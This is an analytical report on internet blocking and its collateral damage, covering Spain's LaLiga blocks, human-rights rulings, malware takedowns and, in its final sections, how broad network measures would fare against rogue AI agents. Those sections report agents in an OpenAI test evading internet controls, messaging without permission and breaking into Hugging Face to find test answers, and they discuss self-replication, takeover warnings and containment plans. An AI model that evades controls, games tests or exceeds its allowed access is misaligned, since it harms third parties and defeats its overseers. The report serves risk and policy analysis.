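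The US government does not have to post a bond. People can sue it for some kinds of negligence by its officials under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act excludes libel. So the owners of sites under mooo.com could not have sued it for libel when ICE showed their visitors a notice about child pornography.

### Constitutional and human rights courts

RootedCON announced its appeal to Spain's Constitutional Court in May 2025. It alleged that the providers violated fundamental rights by voluntarily carrying out the Barcelona judgment, according to a LaLiga press release quoted in Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). On 27 November 2026 a three-judge section declined to hear the case, giving its reasons in two short paragraphs. Such an appeal needs "special constitutional significance" as well as an arguable violation of rights, and the judges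 did not see any.

Van der Sar points out in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that the judges did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful or proportionate. He adds that the court also reportedly turned down a separate appeal from Cloudflare.

RootedCON has mentioned the European Court of Human Rights as a possible next step. An application must normally arrive within four months of the final national decision, so the deadline is probably around the end of March 2027. The applicant must also be directly affected and must have tried the national courts first. A blocked shop is more directly affected than an association, but it does not qualify if it has never gone to a Spanish court. Cloudflare may be the only applicant that clearly meets both conditions.

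#### Two bystanders who won

Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student in Turkey, published his academic work on Google Sites, a free hosting service. In June 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on another user's page, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk. The telecoms authority said it could block the page only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Yıldırım asked for an exception for his own site and lost.

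In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression because Turkish law did not authorise a block on all of Google Sites and the Turkish court had not considered a narrower method. Turkey had to pay him €7,500 for non-financial harm.

Vladimir Kharitonov's case was closer to the Spanish ones. He ran a Russian website with news about electronic publishing. In December 2012 he learned that visitors could not open it because the authorities had blocked an IP address it shared with a site of cannabis-themed folk tales. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the court called it arbitrary to block lawful sites as a side effect of a measure against an illegal one. It criticised Russian law for having no safeguards against this, and found that Kharitonov had had no effective remedy because the national courts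 had not examined what the block did to his site.

Each man had to show that the state had restricted his right to publish, and the government then had to justify the restriction. Neither had to calculate his lost business, as the Barcelona court seemed to expect of Cloudflare and RootedCON. Spain, like Russia, did not require anyone to check who else was using an address. It could argue that the football blocks end with the match and that a judge authorised them, though a judge had authorised the Turkish block too.

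The main drawback is delay. Yıldırım waited three and a half years from the block to the judgment, and Kharitonov waited seven and a half. People in Russia cannot use this route against the current restrictions, because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

#### The EU court's condition

In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), an Austrian case about a site with pirated films, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court may order an internet provider to block a site and let the provider choose the method. The method must make the pirated material at least harder to reach without unnecessarily keeping users from lawful information. Users must also be able to challenge the method in court once they know what it is.

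The EU court expected the provider to choose a blocking method and answer for its side effects, but in Spain LaLiga gives providers the addresses to block. Users can hardly challenge a method they don't know about, and Vodafone told Enric that the ruling allows blocking without disclosing the addresses.

Rights holders have also benefited from *UPC Telekabel*. The Judicial Court of Paris relied on the ruling when extending blocking orders to CDNs and VPN companies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025*. The Paris court reasoned that letting these companies choose how to block sites strikes a fair balance between copyright and other freedoms. The balance is fair only if the companies have a method that spares lawful sites and a reason to choose it.

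### Immunity and the two American bills

Members of the US Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would let federal courts order blocks on foreign pirate sites. Both let providers choose the technical method, but *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* (Van der Sar) shows that they divide the risk of mistakes differently.

| | American Copyright Protection Act | DEFEND IP Act |
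|---|---|---|
| Protects providers from damages | Yes, all of them, from the first day | No |
| Requires a bond from the rights holder | Yes | No |
| Pays the provider's costs | Yes, including staff time, though the court may reduce the sum | If the court decides so; no overheads |
| Compensates for overblocking | Up to $250,000, only for the rights holder's error | No |

The American Copyright Protection Act is the only one that offers bystanders money, but it does so only for the rights holder's errors. That restriction could exclude the most common case. If a rights holder correctly names a pirate site and the provider blocks an address that 20,000 other sites share, the error is the provider's. Bystanders would then get nothing if the provider's protection from damages covers their claims.

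Anyone wrongly cut off under the DEFEND IP Act could try to sue the provider under ordinary law. Section 230(c)(2)(A) might not protect the provider, since obeying a court order is not a voluntary act. But the provider would still have a strong defence in having obeyed the court.

Some companies have acted quickly without immunity. Austrian providers blocked 11 shared addresses over a copyright complaint, and the .me registry suspended t.me within hours of the sanctions. These companies had more to fear from doing too little than from doing too much, and immunity would make that imbalance worse. Supporters of immunity can still argue that a company will hesitate to act if it may have to pay for a mistake, as when the Austrian registry nic.at refused to delete phishing domains without a legal right to do so.

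Immunity is easiest to justify for a company that carries out someone else's decision and has no time to check it, such as a Spanish internet provider that must block an address during a football match. If that company is immune, bystanders bear the loss unless someone else compensates them. The party that requested the block should usually pay, because it chose the target and can limit the damage by leaving shared addresses off its list. By the same reasoning, a government that orders a block in an emergency should usually compensate bystanders from public funds.

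Compensating businesses that are wrongly blocked need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose that 10,000 Spanish businesses each lost €80 in each of 38 rounds. Compensation would come to about €30 million a season, or 5% of LaLiga's lower estimate of its annual losses, €600 million. If blocking recovered a tenth of those losses, compensation would take half of the league's gain. All these inputs except LaLiga's estimate are invented. But if the league would rather give up the blocks than pay the actual compensation, the blocks probably cost others more than they earn the league.

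A fixed payment for each hour of blocking would spare owners the need to prove lost profit, which e360 failed to do, but it would overpay some sites and underpay others. The scheme could pay only sites that had visitors before the block, so that people don't set up empty sites at listed addresses to collect the money. The provider's immunity could end a few hours after someone reports a mistake, which would give the provider time to look up the address.

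## Takedowns that harmed few bystanders, and the steps they took

Network actions that harm only their targets rarely make the news, so the best-known cases are mostly failures. Three large operations against malware caused little reported collateral damage: the blocking of the Conficker worm's domains in 2009, the takedown of Emotet in 2021 and Microsoft's seizure of Lumma Stealer's domains in 2025. In all three, the criminals depended mainly on servers and domain names that few other people used, which made bystanders easier to spare. Most of the evidence about side effects comes from the organisations that took part, which had little reason to look for them.

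### Conficker, 2009

The Conficker worm spread by itself between Windows computers from November 2008 and infected millions of them. Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them all for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names to control the whole network. But researchers who had taken the code apart could calculate the list too, and register the names first. The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet (a network of infected computers) in late 2008, but it could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

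In early 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, several registries, security companies and academics formed a working group to block Conficker's domain names. ICANN waived its fees, which removed the problem that had defeated FireEye. Conficker's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 names a day under 110 top-level domains from 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says all of them did, while The Rendon Group says the vast majority did and a few cited their national rules.

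Some generated names already belonged to real websites. A registry might block such a site by mistake, or millions of infected computers might overwhelm it with requests. Registries therefore compared the lists with their existing domains, and the group researched the matches (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). It contacted legitimate owners in advance and offered to help with the traffic. On 2 March, the security company Sophos warned that Conficker would contact a Southwest Airlines domain on 13 March. The airline redirected the traffic to one of the group's sinkholes the next day.

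If the group running the takedowns could not verify that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. The Rendon Group's study found very few wrongful shutdowns, and the takedown group restored those sites promptly. But the study relied on interviews with 15 of the takedown group's members and doesn't count the wrongful shutdowns. It also mentions that, according to some analysts, China took over domain names that already had owners without researching them first. Those owners may have had nobody to complain to.

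The group missed two names in March 2009, which let the author upgrade more computers to the new version. Piscitello concludes that blocking names at registries does not scale, because the author can always generate more. More names do mean more work for the group, but the new version also made each missed name less useful to the author. A single missed name could reach every computer running the old version, while computers running the new one each tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, or 1%. If they chose them at random, one missed name would reach about 1% of the computers that day, and the author would need about 230 to reach 90%.

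The new version could also get around the block by passing updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April the author used this method to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus programs. No further update had appeared by mid-2010. The block did not clean any computers, though, and about seven million were still infected in October 2009, so registries had to keep blocking names indefinitely.

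### Emotet, 2021

The Emotet malware spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. They ran it from several hundred servers around the world. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), authorities from eight countries took control of these servers in January 2021. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the work.

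The police then used Emotet's own update system to cut infected computers off from the gang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign officers working with the FBI replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The authorities had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, though some were probably clean again by then.

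The police file also contained code to delete Emotet on 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), writing for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the delay gave administrators time to look for other infections, which the file did not remove.

This method does not cut off people who merely share an address with an infected computer. The gang had also stored its malware on hacked web servers, apparently without their owners' knowledge, and blocking those servers could have taken innocent websites offline. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about over 45 addresses where the malware was stored, and told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others.

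Neither agency's announcement mentions harm to bystanders, but both came out within days of the operation, too early to be good evidence that there was none. Unlike blocking, this method also carries the risk that a faulty police file could damage a huge number of computers at once. The uninstaller did have a minor fault that apparently did no harm. It failed to move a file, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

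Emotet stayed down for about ten months, until another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it again in November 2021 (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*). By March 2022 Emotet had about 130,000 infected computers, according to The Hacker News (2022). That was 8% of the earlier figure, which covered a longer period. Its spam campaigns stopped abruptly in April 2023, according to research by the security company ESET reported in SecurityBrief UK.

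### Lumma Stealer, 2025

Eleven years after it cut off No-IP's customers, Microsoft went to court over Lumma Stealer, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords and bank details. Microsoft had found the program on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. The company filed its complaint under seal on 13 May 2025, GeekWire reported. The court ordered third parties to hand over domains that Microsoft believed Lumma's operators controlled, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). No-IP's domains, by contrast, belonged to a company with millions of innocent users.

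Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the company seized or helped take down about 2,300 domains and planned to redirect more than 1,300 of them to its sinkholes. The US Department of Justice seized Lumma's central control system, and Europol and a Japanese police centre helped suspend servers in their regions.

Lumma had hidden its servers behind Cloudflare, as LaLiga says pirate streams do. Cloudflare (2025) acted against the accounts Lumma used and put a warning page in front of their domains, with a test that the malware could not pass. This did not affect Cloudflare's other customers, even those on the same IP addresses. Microsoft also worked with the registries to prevent the criminals from regaining control of the domains by switching name servers.

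Neither company reports any side effects. Both took part in the takedown, so their silence is weak evidence that no bystanders were harmed, but an outage as large as No-IP's would have been hard to hide.

The takedown's effect did not last. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to the usual level in June and July. Lumma's developer said that the main server was in a country the police could not reach, but that they had broken in remotely and wiped its disks twice. Lumma's operators also moved many of their domains from Cloudflare to other providers, including Selectel, a legitimate Russian cloud company.

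Later that year somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Lumma's activity then fell markedly, according to Trend Micro (2025), but rose again from the week of 20 October. Exposing its members may have hurt Lumma more than seizing its domains did, although many customers switched to rival programs such as StealC.

### Eight steps, in order

The three operations and the failures in earlier cases suggest the following procedure. Some steps cause delays or may warn the target, but that is rarely a good reason to skip them.

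1. Ask the host or account provider to remove the target. This can take hours or days, and the provider may warn its customer. The Australian regulator ASIC had a good reason to go further when foreign hosts ignored its requests. The .me registry had no such reason for suspending t.me.

2. Choose the narrowest means that works. Finding it may take weeks, as researchers had to analyse Conficker's code and police had to get into Emotet's servers. A website under a flood of hostile traffic cannot wait that long and may have to refuse whole address ranges for a few hours. A target that moves quickly is a weaker excuse, because Russia blocked 18 million addresses and Telegram still got away.

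3. Take shared addresses and domains off the list. The European Union Intellectual Property Office gives similar advice about shared hosting, and the lookups take only minutes once the data are ready. A live lookup can reach the target's own name server and alert its operator, so a secret operation should use stored DNS records. If the target's address is shared, the planner should return to the CDN or host that can remove one customer.

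4. Test the action on one network or one little-used domain. A few hours are often enough to reveal a serious mistake, but the target may notice. That is a good reason not to seize one of 2,300 criminal domains a day early. Microsoft could still have tested its No-IP servers in secret, by sending them billions of artificial queries for names it owned.

5. Set an end time. This takes no extra time, but a target that knows the date can wait for it. For an address, the block should end when the target leaves, since the next user is likely to be a bystander. A domain that criminals registered for themselves is different, because releasing it may hand control back to them. There it is better to set a date for a review. Conficker's registries asked for such a date and never got a firm one, and some eventually stopped helping.

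6. Publish a contact and the reason for the action. An early announcement would warn the target, but the notice can go up when the action begins. In a case that Microsoft (2026) brought in June against the malware Amadey and StealC, the court sealed the file at first. Microsoft later published the orders with a lawyer's phone number and email address. The wording also needs care, as the mooo.com seizure showed.

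7. Watch for breakage from the first minute. This takes staff but does not delay the action or give it away beforehand. The Conficker group had an automatic check that each name was blocked before the worm was due to use it. It also needed people to deal with complaints, because an automatic check of that kind cannot tell whether the name belongs to an innocent company.

8. Reverse mistakes quickly. Somebody on duty must have the authority to lift the block without another court hearing, and DNS records should have short storage times. The danger is that the target will pose as a bystander. The Conficker group discussed each complaint before it returned a site, which took a short time and seems to have been enough.

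The three successful takedowns did not follow all eight steps. The Conficker operation had no agreed end date, and none of the published accounts describes a trial run. The takedowns were also easier than blocking a pirate stream on a shared Cloudflare address, so their results do not prove that the steps would work as well there.

Waiting for a court order can also take too long. Piscitello notes that some registries would not block Conficker's names without one, and that even a day's delay could matter when the list changed daily. But the names were predictable, and Microsoft says the group later sent registries lists covering several months. A court could therefore have approved many names at once and left time to check whether any had real owners.

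### A provider that refuses and a target that any notice would warn

Suppose a criminal group rents a server from a host that ignores complaints, and the group would move within an hour of any warning. Asking the host would then be pointless or harmful, and testing the action on the real target would reveal the plan. The other six steps remain possible because none requires telling the host or the target anything before the action starts.

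American courts allow this kind of secrecy. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (Southern District of New York, 2025), Google sought an emergency order under seal, and without notice to the defendants, against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. An applicant can still consult innocent companies in confidence. Microsoft did so with Cloudflare and the registries in the Lumma case, but not with No-IP.

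If the target depends on domain names, the registries can suspend them without the host's help. If it uses only IP addresses, the planner can ask the networks that connect the host to the internet to drop traffic to the target's address. This harms no bystanders if nobody else uses that address, but the target can soon move to another one.

The hardest case is a target that shares an address with other customers at a host that refuses to act. If the target can move in an hour, the block protects people for only about an hour, and the planner must weigh that against the harm to everyone else at the address. A block may still be justified, for example if it interrupts an attack on a hospital, but it should end as soon as the target has moved. Leaving it in place for a week would cut off the other customers for another 167 hours without affecting the target.

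Police could also break into the server, as Lumma's developer says they did, though Lumma still recovered. A break-in may spare the host's other customers, but it can violate the law of the country where the server is located, and wiping a shared disk would destroy other customers' data. Blocking Selectel's entire network would have cut off its lawful customers too, and Lumma's operators had already shown they could change providers within weeks.

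## What the cases predict about broad network action against rogue AI agents

No government appears to have blocked large parts of the internet to stop a rogue AI agent, so planners have to rely on proposals, exercises and earlier blocks, mostly against pirates, criminals and messaging apps. The earlier blocks are a good guide to the collateral damage from a wide block, but a poorer guide to whether it would stop an agent. Most of those blocks cut users off from servers, whereas a rogue agent would probably be running on the servers.

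### Proposals for stopping an agent that has spread

The most drastic option is to shut down the whole internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. He considers only an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe, and he describes three methods that responders could combine.

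| Method | What it would take | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| BGP | Nearly all the largest backbone companies withdraw their routes at once | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically |
| DNS | All 12 organisations that run the root servers shut them down | Stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day |
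| Physical links | Thousands of people disconnect cables at hundreds of sites | There are over 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links |

Vermeer considers the DNS method the most feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations are headquartered in US territory and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But he doubts that a very capable AI would depend on the DNS as people do. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Responders would still have to remove it from every machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

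He concludes that existing tools would probably not work reliably, and recommends that countries plan together in advance so that each can act quickly on its own territory. His paper leaves out narrower measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they lack global reach, so his doubts don't apply to them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also covers the narrower measures and sorts them into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down a cloud company's operations in a region or disconnecting parts of the network. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which would probably harm billions of people. Against an AI that resists control, he would keep each measure in place until responders had verified the threat was gone. For accidents, such as AI systems that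 trigger one another, he prefers automatic "circuit breakers" that reset quickly, like those that halt stock trading.

The earlier cases are mainly relevant to Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many places. He also warns that responders may not know which infrastructure the AI depends on and may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Roskomnadzor faced a similar problem when it blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses to cut off Telegram.

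RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. The players first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

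The participants' response in the exercises depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also asked for a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, and for estimates of what their emergency measures would do to society and the economy. The exercises show that experienced people would face this decision without an estimate of the collateral damage, but they cannot show which measures would work, because the organisers wrote the agents' spread into the story.

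### What AI agents could do by late 2026

AI agents have copied themselves between machines in tests, but nobody has shown one sustaining itself for long against realistic obstacles. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four machines on three continents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It weighs two 2025 studies with conflicting findings, neither of which had an agent obtain resources, avoid detection and grow without human help. Models have improved a great deal since those studies.

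The most serious incident so far began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

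These agents were out of control for days, but they were not fully rogue, because they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Once its staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, they began stopping the test runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that agents generally still depend on computing power that a human operator provides. An agent that paid for its own computing power would be much harder to stop this way.

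Experts disagree about how soon that might matter. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one security specialist who calls a complete takeover nearly impossible and another who calls the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched. But a third, Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, says swarms could already do many billions of dollars' worth of damage. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports another objection, that the agents in these incidents were pursuing goals that people had set. The source of the goals matters for judging what an AI wants, but much less for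 deciding whether to disconnect it, since an agent pursuing a badly specified goal can do the same damage.

### Wide blocks hit many bystanders and often miss a moving target

The clearest example is Russia's 2018 block of Telegram, in which Roskomnadzor blocked more than 18 million addresses, very few of which Telegram was using. In Spain, blocking a few addresses cut off hundreds of thousands of domains, and the pirates could move to new addresses. OpenAI had a similar experience on its own systems. It closed the agents' first route to the internet in early July, and by 8 July they had found another.

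The best evidence for broad blocking comes from the study of Snowflake's volunteer-run proxies. In 48 days, Chen and colleagues found about 21,000 proxy addresses, although about 160,000 proxies were available on an average day in June 2025. Blocking the known addresses one by one would have had a limited effect, because proxies kept coming and going. But blocking the 1% of networks with the most proxies would have stopped about 30% of those observed, with little damage to popular websites. A wide block can work better than a narrow one if the target's machines are concentrated in a few networks and new ones keep appearing there.

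Losing 30% of its machines would probably hurt a self-copying agent less than it would hurt Snowflake. Suppose the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, and a block cuts off a share s of them without slowing the rest. The block then sets the agent back by

log₂(1 / (1 − s)) doublings.

Cutting off 30% of the agent's copies sets it back by about half a doubling, cutting off 90% by 3.3 doublings, and cutting off 99% by 6.6. If the number of copies doubled once a day, the 30% block would give responders about 12 more hours. That might be enough time to install an important software fix, but it would not end the incident. The block would be more effective if it also closed off the places where new copies could run.

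The first half of this prediction is close to certain for any block that covers shared addresses. The second half is well supported for targets that can move within minutes, but much less so for those that depend on a few networks.

### The damage is worst in hosting and cloud networks

Large AI models need powerful computers, and most of those available for rent are in data centres. A rogue agent would therefore probably run in a data-centre network, where the Snowflake study found that blocks do the most harm to websites. When Russia blocked Amazon's and Google's addresses, the failures spread to services with no apparent connection to either company, such as dental scanners and motor insurance.

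But a computer that runs AI models may not share its address with any websites. This is why a blocked Amazon address in Spain affected far fewer domains on average than a blocked Cloudflare address. None of the cases measured the effect of blocking only machines with AI processors. Counting affected domains would miss most of the harm from such a block. The block might leave nearly all websites working, but it would cut off the companies and researchers who rent those machines, along with everyone who uses their services.

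The prediction therefore holds for blocks on CDNs and on a cloud company's whole address ranges, but probably not for blocks on particular machines. An outsider can rarely tell which machines to block, but the cloud company can, so the damage depends heavily on whether the company takes part.

### Responders cut off services they need themselves

Blocks have affected people and organisations on the same side as the blocker. Movistar blocked its own support forum. Russian government agencies wanted to use Telegram while another agency was blocking it, and in 2026 the new filters cut off Telegram for soldiers and for governors who used it to warn of drone attacks.

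The network would be even more important in a response to a rogue agent, because responders would use it to find and remove the agent. The police disabled Emotet in 2021 by sending a file to infected computers over the internet. If the network had been shut down first, most of those computers would never have received the file. In July 2026, OpenAI linked the activity on its own systems to the attack on Hugging Face, warned the company and worked with outside specialists. A broad shutdown could have interrupted any of those steps.

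However, none of the earlier responders suffered much. Movistar got its forum back by the next day, and Roskomnadzor took two big Russian internet companies off its blocklist after two hours. Governments and armies also have communication systems that do not depend on the public internet, but these would not be enough against a rogue agent, because many of the people who could deal with it work for private companies. The players in RAND's exercises recognised this and asked for secure communications, backup systems and ways of working with AI companies.

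A small block will probably do no more than embarrass responders. If a block takes a whole country or a large cloud company offline, responders should expect to lose something important. They can reduce this risk with little effort by listing the services and suppliers they need and checking every proposed block against that list. They should also agree in advance on how to contact one another if the internet fails.

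### Tolerance depends on who is hurt, for how long and whether they know why

Microsoft agreed to return No-IP's domains two days after the outage began, and US authorities reversed the seizure of mooo.com in a day and a half. In both cases, the owner of the domain lost all of it at once, soon knew who had taken it and could speak for all its users. Spain's blocks have continued for almost two years. They mostly hurt small businesses for a few hours at a time, and many of the owners never learn the cause.

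This explanation fits the cases, but the cases are few and differ in other ways. For example, Microsoft could end its seizure by agreement, while Spain's providers are bound by a court judgment. Russia's mobile internet shutdowns are stronger evidence against it, because they have continued since May 2025 even though they affect millions of people who know the authorities are responsible. A government that cites a security threat can evidently continue an unpopular measure for a long time, at least if the people it harms have little political power.

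The prediction is therefore plausible but not well established. In a democracy, a block that suddenly cut off a large cloud company would probably bring strong pressure to reverse it within days. A block on scattered addresses could stay in force for months after the agent had left them, as many entries on Italy's Piracy Shield did after pirates moved on. Pressure to lift a block could also conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule of keeping measures in place until the threat is gone, because it is hard to prove that no copy of an agent remains.

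Fear of the agent might make people more patient. In two of RAND's four exercises, the players discussed how the public would react, first because they worried about panic and later because people might try to deal with the agents on their own. The closest real case is again Russia, where the official reason for the shutdowns is the threat of drone attacks. Wartime censorship makes it hard to know what people there think.

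### Wrong targets and slow redress recur

Responders can target an address or domain that other people also use, as happened in Australia in 2013 and with mooo.com. They can also blame the wrong party for the attack, which was the main worry in RAND's exercises. The earlier cases provide a lot of evidence about the first mistake and very little about the second.

The Hugging Face incident shows how both could happen with AI agents. Agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July. Anyone who had retaliated during those nine days could easily have targeted the wrong party. The agents had also taken over a legitimate application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal, and used it as a base for later attacks. A victim who traced an attack to that application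 and blocked its address would have blocked a customer who had done nothing wrong.

On the other hand, four days from public disclosure to a firm answer is fairly quick for a complicated attack. OpenAI could give that answer because it had records of what its agents had done. The company behind a commercial model will often have such records, but if an agent runs an openly available model on rented or stolen computers, there may be no central record.

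Bystanders have nearly always had to wait for redress. Vladimir Kharitonov waited seven and a half years for a judgment against Russia, and Spanish site owners have so far received nothing. A government that blocked a cloud company in an emergency could set up a compensation fund within weeks. No legal obstacle would have prevented the governments in the earlier cases from doing this, but none of them did.

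Mistakes about addresses are therefore very likely in any fast, broad action. Slow redress is likely too, unless a government arranges payment in advance. The risk of blaming the wrong attacker is harder to estimate. Smith and colleagues report that players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The term "no-regret" is a little misleading, because isolating a data centre also cuts off its lawful customers.

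### How rogue agents differ from the earlier targets

#### Traffic between servers

In Spain, Italy, Austria, Australia and Russia, internet providers stopped their own customers from reaching certain servers. That can work against a pirate stream because it cuts off the viewers. It would do little against agents in data centres, because traffic between two data centres usually doesn't pass through a consumer provider's network, but it could still cut millions of people off from lawful services at the blocked addresses.

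Action against traffic between servers has to come from the host, the cloud company or the networks that connect them. There are fewer examples of this, and the results are mixed. In 2011, Spamhaus got A2B to stop carrying CyberBunker's traffic, but CyberBunker stayed online through other connections. A block by the networks that connect a data centre could cause more collateral damage than a national block on the same addresses, because it can affect customers all over the world.

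#### Scarce computing hardware

Telegram needed only ordinary servers to relay its messages, which almost any hosting company could supply, but an agent needs enough computing power to run an AI model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can cut off an agent's access to it, and an agent using an openly available model still depends on whoever supplies its computers.

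A block could be far more efficient against an agent that is slow to move. In the simple model of the Telegram block, the regulator had to block 65,536 addresses for each minute of downtime, because Telegram needed only two minutes to move. If an agent needed ten hours to find suitable hardware, the number would fall to about 218.

The ten-hour figure is invented, and the advantage may shrink. The model that copied itself across three continents has about 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single data-centre processor. The most capable models need much more memory, so for now the most dangerous agents should be able to run in the fewest places.

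#### Help from cloud companies

In 2018, Amazon and Google did not give Roskomnadzor the help it wanted in silencing a messaging app. They would have much stronger reasons to help against a rogue agent, which might be stealing their computing power or attacking their customers. Cloudflare, which has resisted LaLiga's blocks, acted against Lumma Stealer's accounts without affecting its other customers. A cloud company can suspend one account in minutes, and the agent's other copies in the same cloud may be easy to find once staff know what to look for.

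Some hosts ignore all complaints, and a company in a hostile country may suspect that a request for help is an excuse for spying or sabotage. But the more companies cooperate, the less reason there is for a broad block. The case for one is strongest when an agent is running at a company that refuses to help, and even then the block can concentrate on that company's connections.

#### Lawful agents at the same addresses

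Many companies now run AI agents, often in the same clouds and sometimes with the same models that a rogue agent would use. From outside, their traffic may look very similar to a rogue agent's, since both kinds of agent send many automated requests around the clock. A filter that blocks AI agents based on their behaviour could therefore disable customer service, programming tools and scheduled payments, even if it was meant to stop only one rogue system.

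The earlier cases are only partly comparable to action against rogue AI agents. Cisco blocked a fifth of requests to dynamic DNS names as malicious, and Russia's VPN filters may have disrupted bank payments. Broad filters like these will do more collateral damage as lawful agents take over more work, whereas scarce hardware and cooperative cloud companies make narrow action more effective.

#### Higher stakes

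LaLiga says piracy costs it up to €700 million a year. Amodei's warning concerns hundreds of billions of dollars, and Vermeer considers threats to human survival. A measure that would be outrageous for protecting a football league could be reasonable against such a threat. But higher stakes do not make an ineffective block work, and they increase the harm from a block that hinders responders.

### Weighing a block: an illustrative example

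A planner can compare the options by acting only if

p × H × r > C.

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm it would do if nobody acted, r is the share of that harm the measure would avert, and C is the collateral damage. Blocking the wrong addresses lowers r, not p, because a block can miss a real threat.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rogue agent is spreading and would do $100 billion in damage. The expected harm, p × H, is then $5 billion. The planner considers three measures, each lasting a day.

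| Measure | r | C | Benefit if H is $100 billion | Benefit if H is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies suspend suspected accounts | 30% | $0.05 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 billion |
| Providers block one cloud company's address ranges | 5% | $2 billion | $0.25 billion | $25 billion |
| The country shuts down its internet | 20% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |

With the lower value of H, only the suspensions pass the test. The address block would have to avert 40% of the harm to pass, and the shutdown would fail even if it averted all of it. With the higher value, all three measures pass, and the address block has to avert only 0.4% of the harm. When the possible harm is large enough, almost any measure with some chance of working seems justified.

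The planner should therefore also ask what a broad measure adds to a narrow one. Suppose the address block would raise the share of harm averted from 30% to 33%. The extra three points are worth $0.15 billion with the lower value of H, far less than the $2 billion cost, but $15 billion with the higher one. A broad block can therefore be worth adding when H is very large, even if it averts little additional harm as a share of the total.

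The answer is different if the broad measure interferes with the narrow one. Suppose a national shutdown stopped cloud companies from finding and suspending accounts, so that the two measures together averted 20% of the harm instead of the 30% that suspensions would avert alone. With H at $10 trillion, the shutdown would cause $20 billion in collateral damage and add $50 billion to the expected harm from the agent. With a higher H, the shutdown would do even more harm.

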